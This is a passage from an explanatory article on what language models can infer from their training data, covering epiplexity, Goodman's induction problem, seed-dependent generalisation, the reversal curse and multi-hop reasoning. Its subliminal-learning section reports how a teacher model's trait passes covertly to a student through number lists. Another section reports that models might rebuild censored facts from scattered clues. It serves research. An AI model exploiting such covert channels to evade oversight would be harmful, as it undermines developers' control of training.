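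A further experiment with rule 54 supports this reading. Some models had to predict the final row directly, while others could work through the intermediate rows. The direct models had to find shortcuts, probably by learning which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Epiplexity at first rose with computing power as the direct models learned more of these shortcuts. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. They had most likely learned to apply the rule, which left them with less to learn than observers with less computing power. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a related point about simulated markets, where the epiplexity can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code.

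### Working backwards

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an example in 2019 of how prediction can require more than the data's author had to do. Near the end of a murder mystery, the detective announces the culprit's name. To predict that name reliably, a model has to work out from the clues who did it. The author may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards, and so never had to solve the case. (A model might also do fairly well by betting on the least likely suspect.)

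Finzi and colleagues built two experiments on this idea that hide part of the input. In one, they ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid the first *h* cells of the starting row, which left 2^*h* possible starting rows. The models' loss settled at *h* bits, as expected if they considered every possible row and ruled out those that didn't fit the output so far. The computing power they needed grew exponentially with *h*, and their epiplexity also grew.

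The other experiment used random sequences drawn from a set of eight symbols. For each symbol, a table gave the probabilities of the next symbol, and the generating program looked them up. The model received the table with the entries for some symbols missing, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols. It learned to use the visible entries, and later also learned to estimate the missing ones by tracking what had followed each symbol so far in the sequence. Its final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that uses both methods. Epiplexity was highest when only part of the table was missing, because the model then needed both methods.

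The model can't have copied this strategy from the generating program, because nothing in that program estimates probabilities from past symbols. A model can therefore learn something that the process behind its data doesn't contain. The strategy may still have followed from that process, since a mathematician who knew how the sequences arose could have worked out the best way to predict them.

The order of the data can matter in a similar way. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games from Lichess. One version of the data gave each game's moves and then its final position, and the other reversed this order. For an observer with unlimited time, the order makes no difference to the total information. But replaying the moves to find the final position is easy, and inferring the moves from the final position is much harder, just as factoring 1,591 is harder than multiplying 43 by 37.

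With enough computing power, the models that saw the position first had a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. With little computing power there was no difference, presumably because both groups had learned only surface patterns. Training on the same games in a different order also gave the models different abilities. After fine-tuning on two new tasks, the two groups did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the models that had seen the position first were significantly better at judging how large an advantage a position gives.

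A short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but no computer could ever finish running it. AlphaZero's network is a far longer program that chooses good moves quickly. Kolmogorov's measure sets no limit on running time, so the short program makes the network redundant. The time-bounded account rules out the short program, so the network's length counts as something learned.

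### How far these results reach

The theorems about pseudorandom generators assume that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is quick to compute, but no fast method can reverse it except with negligible probability. Most cryptography relies on these functions, but nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 don't rule out one-way functions, because those algorithms still take far longer than polynomial time.

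Even with that assumption, the theorems establish much more about noise than about structure. Finzi and colleagues prove that for some data, epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a million bits of data, that could be as little as a few dozen bits, and the proof doesn't identify any such data. They think the epiplexity of a program's output can probably exceed the program's length by any amount, but they haven't proved this. The case that computing creates structure, and not just noise, therefore depends on the experiments.

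The results of those experiments depend on the kind of model used, as rule 30 shows. The formal definition covers every program that runs within the time limit, but the researchers took measurements with only one type of neural network, trained in particular ways. They also used two estimation methods, which usually rank datasets similarly, though one typically gives figures several times larger than the other. *Two Problems for Sophistication* examined earlier attempts to separate structure from noise and concluded that it may be impossible to measure structure objectively. Epiplexity avoids part of this problem by defining structure relative to an observer, so a figure means little unless the observer is also specified.

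High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that a model can use what it has learned on other tasks, because epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, and that structure may be irrelevant elsewhere. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) call the link between epiplexity and wider usefulness "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original work. They trained a separate small model on each of five types of text, including Wikipedia and computer code. Epiplexity correlated strongly with average scores on seven other tasks (*r* = 0.88), but this correlation is based on only five data points.

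They then used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose training data. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this data averaged 43.3 per cent on ten tests, compared with 42.2 per cent without selection and 42.8 per cent with the best existing method. For a model a tenth of that size, the advantage over the existing method was only 0.1 points. These results favour the hypothesis, but the effect is small.

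Epiplexity is also limited as a guide to what is implicit in training data because it is a property of a whole dataset. The epiplexity of the Tarn corpus would be a single number, and we couldn't determine from it whether the corpus contains the seating order or the claim about glass.

### Information or access

Other researchers accept that limited observers gain something by computing, but don't want to call it information. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that the data processing inequality limits the information available from the data, and that computing only changes how much of it a learner can reach. They write that a larger search increases access to "consequences already implicit in fixed data", whereas an observation or experiment can supply something new.

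They illustrate this with a row of *n* positions, one of which holds a 1 while the rest hold 0s. The row as a whole settles where the 1 is, but a learner who can inspect only *b* positions gains, on average,

> log₂ *n* − ((*n* − *b*)/*n*) log₂(*n* − *b*) bits

Suppose the 1 is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 positions, so that finding it gives 10 bits. A learner who inspects half of them has an even chance of finding it and gaining all 10 bits. Otherwise the learner has halved the possibilities and gains 1 bit. The average gain is 5.5 bits. Inspecting more positions raises the average, up to a maximum of 10 bits.

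Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, makes a similar distinction. One of his examples is a matrix, a grid of numbers that can describe how to stretch and turn a shape. Rewriting a matrix in a simpler form can make its effect easy to see, although the original already determined that effect. In another example, a reasoner with a limited computational budget goes from 3 usable bits to 5 by reasoning, while one with an unlimited budget had all 5 from the start. Karpowicz also proves that unlimited reasoning creates no information, but the proof assumes that two bodies of knowledge contain equal information whenever unlimited reasoning leads from them to the same conclusions, which is already nearly everything in the theorem.

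The dispute is therefore mostly about the word "information". Zenil and colleagues could agree that the million-bit string looks random to any fast observer, and Finzi and colleagues state that its Shannon entropy is no more than the length of the seed. Neither side disputes the data processing inequality. "Access" is the clearer word for what a solver gains from the seating puzzle, since the constraints already fixed the order. "Information" is more natural for what fills AlphaZero's network, which somebody has to store and pay for. The newer term "epiplexity" is becoming ambiguous too. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses it both for the length of a time-limited program and for the mutual information between a learner and its environment, and the data processing inequality limits only the mutual information.

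A factual question remains about how far a model can improve by training on its own output. Zenil and colleagues calculate that if a new model learns only to reproduce an old one's output, it can at best become an exact copy. With limited samples it will usually be worse, because rare outputs drop out by chance. In a simple version of this process, each generation learns from 100 samples of the previous one and loses on average 1 per cent of the remaining diversity. After 100 generations, about 37 per cent of the original diversity is left.

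Su and colleagues tested something close to this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One copy generated text and another trained on it. After fine-tuning on a set of language tasks, the second copy averaged 76.0, against 73.9 for the original model. When the researchers also rewarded the first copy for producing text with high epiplexity, the average rose to 76.7. The extra text contained no new human writing, so any gain must have come from making better use of what GPT-2 already contained. But scores varied considerably between runs, the training made the models worse at predicting real web text, and it had practically no effect on models that started from random weights. Su and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

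Zenil and colleagues agree that a system can improve on its own output if something outside the model determines which results are good. The rules do this in chess, and a proof checker does it in mathematics. But by their measure, neither supplies much information. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, so most of what AlphaZero gained from millions of games was access to the rules' consequences.

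Such a criterion doesn't guarantee steady progress, though. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports experiments in which one language model sets tasks for another to solve. Induction tasks contained substantially more learnable information than deduction or abduction tasks. Making the solver larger increased the amount it could learn up to a point, then reduced it. Rewards alone did not keep the models improving over repeated rounds.

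## What the learner adds to the data

Forecasting next spring's flood from the Tarn corpus requires an expectation that the future will resemble the past in some particular respect. The sixty recorded floods cannot supply that expectation, so no amount of computing will derive the forecast from them alone.

### Two forecasts from sixty floods

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with emeralds in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), and the lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* set out his argument. Someone who has seen a thousand green emeralds concludes that all emeralds are green. Goodman then invents the word "grue" for anything that is green and has been observed before now, or is blue and has not. All thousand emeralds are grue as well as green, so the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that all emeralds are grue, which means that the next one found will be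 blue.

The same trick works on the bridge. We can define "drood" so that the road droods in any of the first sixty springs since the bridge opened if it floods, and in any later spring if it stays dry. We could then rewrite sentence 3 of the corpus as "The road has drooded in each of the sixty springs" without changing the events it reports. A reader who expects this pattern to continue will forecast a dry road in the sixty-first spring.

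The date in the definition of "drood" doesn't rule it out, because "flood" would also need a date for people who grew up with "drood" and its opposite, "flry", which covers dry springs among the first sixty and flooded ones afterwards. They would have to define flooding as drooding in the first sixty springs and flrying from then on. Goodman's answer was that "green" suits predictions better than "grue" because people have a long record of using it to make them. That seems sensible, but this record is not in the eight sentences.

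The no-free-lunch theorem in computer science is a more general version of the problem. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) loosely summarises it as saying that no learning algorithm beats another on average if any function could have generated the data. For example, the road at the Tarn Bridge can flood or stay dry in each of the next ten springs, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, all consistent with the corpus. If we count them equally, then whatever happened in earlier springs, half of the sequences still possible have a flood in the next one. A forecaster who always predicts a flood will therefore be right in five springs out of ten on average, and so will one who always predicts a dry road.

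To do better, a learner has to favour some sequences over others before seeing the outcome. This preference is its inductive bias. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that we can justify a learning method only relative to a set of assumptions. In practice nobody thinks all 1,024 sequences are equally likely, but the reasons for rejecting that assumption come from somewhere other than sentence 3.

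### Same data, different seeds

A neural network's inductive bias comes from its design, its training method, and partly from chance. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in a random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Researchers can therefore train many copies of a network that differ only in their seeds and see which conclusions the copies share.

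McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence entails another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small added component and the order of the training examples. On new examples similar to the training data, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers also tested pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not entail the second. On these, the copies scored between 0 and 66.2 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The worst copies had probably learned to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words, a shortcut that works on most of the training examples.

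BERT's training examples came from ordinary text, so nobody can list all the rules that fit them. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a case where the main rivals are known. They trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. A network could succeed by checking that a string has as many closing brackets as opening ones, or by also checking that the brackets are properly nested. The training data contained no string on which these two rules disagree:

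| Example | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | yes | yes | training |
|) | no | no | training |
| )( | yes | no | final test only |

All 270 networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar strings. In the final test, most followed one of the two main rules. A small third group judged strings by their first bracket alone, although that rule gets half of the bad strings in the training data wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks learned the first-bracket rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar strings. Networks with a single layer never learned to check nesting. Those with two or three layers could learn either of the main rules, depending on the random seed and the training settings.

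Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar split with English grammar. A network that turns "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" may have learned to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or just to move the first auxiliary. For "The guest who was late has left", the correct rule gives "Has the guest who was late left?" and the crude one gives "Was the guest who late has left?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, but some of the other sentences had a nested structure that favours the correct one. When 10 per cent of those other sentences had this structure, some of the 80 copies of the network scored about 0 per cent on sentences where the rules differ, and others scored between 80 and 100. Even when all the other sentences had it, some copies learned the crude rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) also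 reports that some networks switch back and forth between the two rules during training while their accuracy on familiar sentences stays steady, so the result can depend on when training stops.

These networks are tiny, and the researchers made the bracket and grammar data ambiguous on purpose. Larger networks are sometimes more consistent. When Zhao and colleagues scrambled part of a language model and retrained it, some copies with half a billion parameters relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions and others didn't, while all the copies three times as large did. But in the grammar experiment, the deeper networks still followed different rules. More varied data would eliminate more of the rival rules, though no finite dataset can eliminate them all.

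### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between each planet and the sun. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that can predict orbits also learns about the force. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect match).

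They then fine-tuned the network to output the strength of the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

> *F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A second program searched for a formula that matched the network's answers. For five different samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. Three left out distance altogether, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

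This comparison was somewhat unfair to the network. A planet's own mass is part of Newton's formula but has almost no effect on the planet's orbit, so the network could learn very little about it from the positions, while the comparison model received it directly. That doesn't explain why distance dropped out, though, since the network had the positions of both bodies.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models trained on the board game Othello, which nearly always predicted legal moves. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, the models often got the pieces wrong, but in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. They had apparently learned only as much about the board as their training task required.

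A follow-up from February 2026 traced part of the trouble with the orbits to the format of the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not pile up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use, and measured how well they could read off physical quantities from its internal activity. The figures are again *R*²:

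| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Under Newton's laws, two successive positions are enough to work out the next one. A network limited to two positions sees too little of the path to fit an ellipse, so it has to find something like the force. With a hundred positions, it can fit the ellipse and continue the curve, which also made its long-range forecasts more accurate. The same orbits therefore led to Newton's account or Kepler's, depending on how many positions the network was given. But Liu and colleagues chose a window of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. They also had to know which quantities to look for inside the networks, none of which wrote out a law.

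These results count against a view that Pietsch defends in *Nothing New Under the Sun*. He argues that language models infer general laws from text "without any hypothetical assumptions concerning the modeled subject matter", and that the only assumptions they need concern the design of the network, such as its number of layers. But a window of two positions determined what the network learned about planets, even though it is not a statement about planets. An assumption about design can therefore have the same effect as an assumption about the subject.

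### A love of cats in lists of numbers

In all of these experiments, the data at least concern the same subject as the conclusion. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used largely the same procedure:

1. Instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
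2. Discard every answer that contains anything except such numbers and the marks between them.
3. Fine-tune another model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

The student often names cats far more than it did before. Cloud and colleagues saw this mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model. This is probably because a network uses many of the same weights for numbers and animals, so a change that makes the student better at imitating the teacher's numbers can also make it favour cats. Learning the same numbers would have different side effects in a network with different weights. Nief and colleagues report that earlier work found the effect depends on the points in the lists where teacher and student would choose different digits, and vanishes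 if training skips those points.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, whose size is set by a number called its rank. In one experiment, on a preference for wolves, the student named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, the figure was 1 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. When the researchers adjusted all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. Changing the student's name from Qwen to ChatGPT in its standing instructions between training and testing cut the 50.4 per cent to 19.9. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of the training method. That may be too strong, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't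 publish how its fine-tuning service works.

The numbers can be evidence of the teacher's preference, even though they contain no mention of animals and a list like 378, 232, 489 is consistent with any preference at all. Suppose that at certain points in the lists, a teacher told to love cats chooses a particular digit 51 per cent of the time, and the same model without the instruction chooses it 49 per cent of the time. One such choice is very weak evidence, but 10,000 of them would typically favour the right hypothesis by about 3,000 to 1. Anyone with a copy of the teacher's base model could estimate these percentages by running it with and without the instruction. To anyone else, the digits would look arbitrary. So the fact that somebody told the teacher to love cats is implicit in the numbers, provided that the background knowledge *K* includes the base model.

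The student, however, comes to favour cats itself, rather than concluding that the teacher does. Even perfect evidence that somebody else loves cats is no reason to love them. Although the numbers were evidence of the teacher's preference, they caused the student's preference without supporting it as a premise would. It is therefore misleading to call that preference an implicit conclusion of the data. It was an effect of the data, and whether the data would have that effect depends on the kind of student.

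### What a model can report about itself

Felix Binder and colleagues turned the difference between data and learner into a test in 2024. Their definition of an introspective fact comes to this:

> A fact about a model M1 is introspective if M1 reports it correctly when asked, but a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not.

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model, M1, to predict features of its own answers, such as whether a number it would give is even or odd. They fine-tuned a stronger model, M2, on records of how M1 had behaved. The reasoning is that if facts about M1's answers were implicit in the training data, M2 could work them out. M1 still predicted itself better than M2 could, and giving M2 more records didn't close the gap. In the online discussion *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the researchers contrast these facts with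 the name of the 42nd US president's mother. Any capable model can piece that name together from its training data, but they argue that the data do not imply what M1 would answer.

One objection is that training is a calculation. Anyone with the training data, program and seed can in principle repeat it, get an exact copy of M1 and ask the copy the question. Every fact about M1's answers would then follow from how M1 was made, and none of those facts would be introspective.

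The random initial weights are not part of the data. If a two-layer network can learn either rule depending on its seed, studying the bracket strings won't reveal which one a particular network learned. But this doesn't fix the definition. A seed is only a number, which developers often record, and whether M1 can introspect shouldn't depend on whether somebody kept a note of it. Some facts about a model are also the same for every seed. A researcher who didn't know M1's seed could train a hundred similar models and report whatever they all have in common.

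A better reply is to limit M2's resources, for example by not letting it train a copy of M1. The definition then works, but which facts count as introspective depends on the limit and on how good M2 is. A fact could stop being introspective because somebody built a better M2, even though M1 had not changed.

Passing the test also doesn't establish that M1 examines itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a difference in training data or inductive biases could by itself explain why one of two models predicts itself better. When M1 is asked whether its next number would be even, it may work out the number and check. M2 may do the same in its own way and get a different number. In that case M1 does better because its prediction and its behavior come from the same habits, and the test has detected what a learner adds to its data, not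 introspection.

### Would an ideal learner settle the matter?

When data support a conclusion without entailing it, then, "implicit" describes a pair, the data and a learner. Because chance plays a part in training, it is best to allow degrees:

> A conclusion *C* is implicit in training data *D* for a learner *L* to degree *p* if a share *p* of the copies of *L* reach *C* when trained on *D* with only the random seed varying.

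Agreement between copies of a model can be very high. All 100 copies of BERT gave the same correct answer to 6,526 of the 9,815 familiar test examples. All 100 were also wrong about another 526, so agreement does not show that an answer is true.

What the data imply depends on more than the data, even if we define it as whatever the best possible learner would conclude, rather than a flawed real one. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) offers some support for this definition, arguing that real problems share a great deal of structure and that the biases of neural networks suit it well. The no-free-lunch theorem may then have little practical importance. That is plausible, and it would help explain why machine learning works at all. But such a learner is the best one for a world like ours, and a given dataset may not contain the facts about what that world is like.

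A more ambitious proposal is to use a learner that prefers simple explanations and rules out nothing a computer could calculate. Ray Solomonoff developed this idea in the 1960s, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, examines it. One version combines the forecasts of every predictor that a computer could run. Each predictor gets a starting weight, and gains or loses influence according to how well it does. The combination comes with a strong guarantee. If a predictor's starting weight is *w*, the combination's total loss, measured in bits, never exceeds that predictor's by more than

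> −log₂ *w*

For a weight of 1/1,024 this is 10 bits, however long the sequence runs.

Goodman's problem returns in the choice of weights. A predictor that always expects a flood and one that always expects the road to drood have both forecast the last sixty springs perfectly, so their weights have grown by the same factor and the ratio between them hasn't changed. If the flood predictor started with a thousand times the weight of its rival, it still has a thousand times the weight. Giving more weight to shorter programs doesn't settle which should start ahead, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and a language could have "drood" built in. Only the next spring can separate the two. The effect of the starting weights often fades with enough data, but not always. Sterkenburg notes that for any two predictors of the kind Solomonoff's approach finally arrives at, there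 are infinite sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree.

No one could run this ideal learner either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 that, simplified, goes as follows. Suppose some program eventually learns to predict every sequence a computer can generate. A computer could then use that program to generate a new sequence of 0s and 1s. At each step, it would run the program to get the probability of each digit, then choose a digit whose probability is at most one half. The program would never learn to predict this sequence, so no such program exists.

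Real networks do not share a single standard of simplicity either. Weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, is supposed to steer networks towards simpler solutions. In the bracket experiment, it made networks with one or three layers more likely to count brackets, but two-layer networks more likely to check nesting.

The flood forecast is still not arbitrary, because people have watched other rivers and roads and have made successful predictions using "flood" but never "drood". A language model can likewise use what it learned from the rest of its training data to interpret the eight sentences. But there is no further text to help it interpret the training data as a whole, and what it concludes from that data depends on its design, its training and its random seed.

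## Conclusions a model can draw from scattered training facts

A language model fine-tuned on sentence 1 of the Tarn corpus, "Ingrid Lind designed the Tarn Bridge", may well fail when asked who designed the Tarn Bridge, even if it reliably completes "Ingrid Lind designed the" with the name of the bridge. Anyone who remembered the sentence could answer. Real models are far from logically omniscient, so researchers need experiments to find out which consequences of its training data a model can infer.

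### Reasoning without written steps

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning doesn't appear in the context window. The context window is the text the model is processing, including what it has written so far.

In one of Evans's examples, the question is which writer won the Nobel Prize in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model told to answer immediately may reply "Camilo José Cela". It has presumably combined two facts, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year, within a single forward pass, which is one run of the network's calculations from input to next token. If the model first writes "Taylor Swift was born in 1989", it is reasoning in context instead. Evans concedes that researchers often can't be sure whether a model reasoned or remembered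 the answer, so they look for questions that probably nobody has asked before.

Out-of-context reasoning can be deductive, inductive or abductive:

| Form | What the training data contain | What the model concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | Swift's year of birth; the prizewinner for that year | Cela won in the year Swift was born |
| Inductive | thousands of distances between "City 50337" and known cities | City 50337 is Paris |
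| Abductive | a description of a chatbot, Pangolin, that always replies in German | some German replies came from Pangolin |

Evans suggests that in the inductive case, part of the reasoning may happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to predict its examples.

### The reversal curse

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that required "B is A". They called this the reversal curse. For example, a model trained on the invented fact that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" could answer what Barrington had directed, but not who had directed it.

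The shorthand is slightly imprecise, since "a whale is a mammal" doesn't imply that a mammal is a whale. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a failure only where the original fact supports the reversed one. Barrington's and Lind's cases both qualify.

The reversal curse still affects models that learn only by predicting the next token. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this on four sets of invented facts. The training data gave many other facts in both directions, which should have taught the models that the relations were reversible, but they still scored close to 0 per cent on reversed questions. Models did better when they were trained to restore hidden words in each sentence. Gemma, a Google model, then named the right celebrity 45 per cent of the time, and BERT,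 which fills gaps using the words on both sides, did so 86.4 per cent of the time. But if the celebrity's name was never hidden in training, both scores fell to 0. The models had to practise producing the name from the rest of the sentence, which is very close to practising the reversed question.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity for a fact and for its reverse. In Gemma, the difference between the two looked much like the difference between two unrelated facts. The model seemed to have stored the fact separately for each direction.

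Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a stranger remedy. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data and left out the reversed facts. A model with a billion parameters then answered 50 per cent of reversed questions, up from almost none. These sentences tell a reader nothing, and the larger dataset entails practically nothing about who married whom that the smaller one didn't. Even so, the model could draw conclusions from one that it couldn't draw from the other. (Another format they suggest, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", gives more help, since it has the model produce a wife's name after a mention of her husband.)

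People who use chatbots rarely notice the reversal curse, probably because the web states most well-known facts in both directions. The curse concerns facts stored in the weights, and models are much better at reversing a fact that appears in the prompt.

### Finding what lies behind the examples

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, including Evans, tested in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) whether models could infer something that no single training document revealed. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on distances and directions between known cities and five disguised ones. A typical example gave the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the disguised ones, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer, and added small errors to the distances.

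The model saw about 5,000 examples for each disguised city, none of which was a question about what the city was. It named the city correctly 56 per cent of the time on average when asked afterwards, without the examples and without writing out any steps.

A person could do this with a globe and a pair of compasses. One exact distance places the city on a circle around Sydney. A second usually narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third shows which one is correct. If the distances were exact, the conclusion would follow deductively from them and an atlas. It is an induction only because the distances contain errors. The atlas is part of the background knowledge *K*, and the model had acquired it in earlier training.

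The same paper describes four other tasks, with mixed results:

- **Functions.** The model learned input and output pairs for 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names. It could usually write a definition of the simple ones, such as *x* + 14, but struggled with more complex ones. It could also work out an input from an output, despite having seen only the opposite order. The researchers think it escaped the reversal curse here because it already knew how to invert simple functions.
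- **Unnamed functions.** When each example came from one of two functions and nothing indicated which, the model identified the pair more often than a baseline did, but still poorly.
- **Coins.** Telling a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that does so 80 per cent of the time takes at least 122 tosses for 90 per cent confidence. Models seldom stated the bias accurately. But those trained on the 80 per cent coin gave that answer a higher probability than the others did, and the researchers could use these probabilities to tell which coin 22 of 24 models had seen.
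- **Hidden bits.** The model saw whether sums of several hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even. It gave the correct value of each hidden digit a probability of 80 per cent on average.

The coin result shows that a conclusion can leave a trace in a model even when the model cannot reliably state it. Someone who read only the model's answers would have underestimated what it had learned.

GPT-3.5 did worse when it received up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than when it was trained on them, and it essentially failed on the tasks with cities, coins and hidden bits. With reversed facts, models usually do better when the facts are in the prompt. The comparison here is somewhat biased against prompting, because the researchers chose tasks to suit training and didn't let the model write out its reasoning. GPT-4 also did better with prompting in preliminary tests.

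Their practical concern was that a developer might censor a dangerous fact from the training data but leave clues from which a model could reconstruct it. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this in a realistic case, where the clues would be mixed with a lot of irrelevant text.

Abduction has proved harder. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, without any sample replies. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then put sample replies from one chatbot into the conversation, as if GPT-4o had written them, and asked it what its name was and how it behaved.

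GPT-4o often identified itself as Pangolin after seeing German replies, but was poor at naming the other two chatbots. Seeing Axolotl's replies even made it less likely to give the name Axolotl. It was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, which is unsurprising, since it could describe the behaviour from the replies alone but needed a fact from training to give the name. It usually failed to connect the replies to that fact.

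### Combining two facts

In the simplest deductive test, a model must combine two facts that have a person or thing in common. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 married couples. For example, one training document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model then had to say where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included this question and its answer, so that the model could learn to combine the facts. The researchers tested it on the other 243.

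All four models, including GPT-4o, could recall the separate facts and did well on the combined question when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure it, training had not made the right city more likely than a random one.

A network processes text in layers, one after another. If Hay's birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than the marriage, the network identifies Russ's spouse too late to look up her birthplace. The researchers therefore forced the marriages into earlier layers and the birthplaces into later ones, but this didn't help. Training the network to represent the spouse internally partway through the calculation didn't help either.

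Two other changes helped. Models scored above chance when both facts appeared in the same training document, though they may only have learned to associate Russ with Showing. The second change, inventing only one of the two facts, produced more convincing evidence. The researchers taught Llama 3, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, that a fictitious person called Nadia Hassan-Virtanen had Scala as her favourite programming language. They then asked who had created her favourite language. Nobody had written about Nadia before, so the model couldn't have memorised the answer. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20 per cent of the combined questions correctly. It knew the real-world fact only about 65 per cent of the time, so its score was roughly a third of what it would have achieved by combining the facts perfectly.

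The model can therefore combine facts in a single pass, but not reliably. Balesni and colleagues don't know why one natural fact makes such a difference.

A later experiment suggests an explanation. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, 2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered 97 per cent of questions about single facts, but almost none that required combining two, such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people. With the best mixture of formats, the models answered 76 per cent of new two-step questions about those people. The figure stayed at 1 per cent for people who had never appeared in such text.

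Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a general method for combining facts. That would fit the results with Scala, which appears on the web in many combinations, whereas Hay appeared only in the researchers' data. But the models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones may not have the same limits.

### Countries, years and longer chains

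Testing models on real facts has a different problem, because they may reach the answer by a shortcut. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may say "the United States" only because the two names often appear together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, searched 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document. They also excluded answers that a model gave even when the question didn't say whom it was about. In an earlier test of this kind, 85 per cent of the questions were open to the first shortcut.

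They then counted how often models answered a combined question when they knew both facts separately. The results depended on what linked the facts:

| Model | Link is a country | Link is a year | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |

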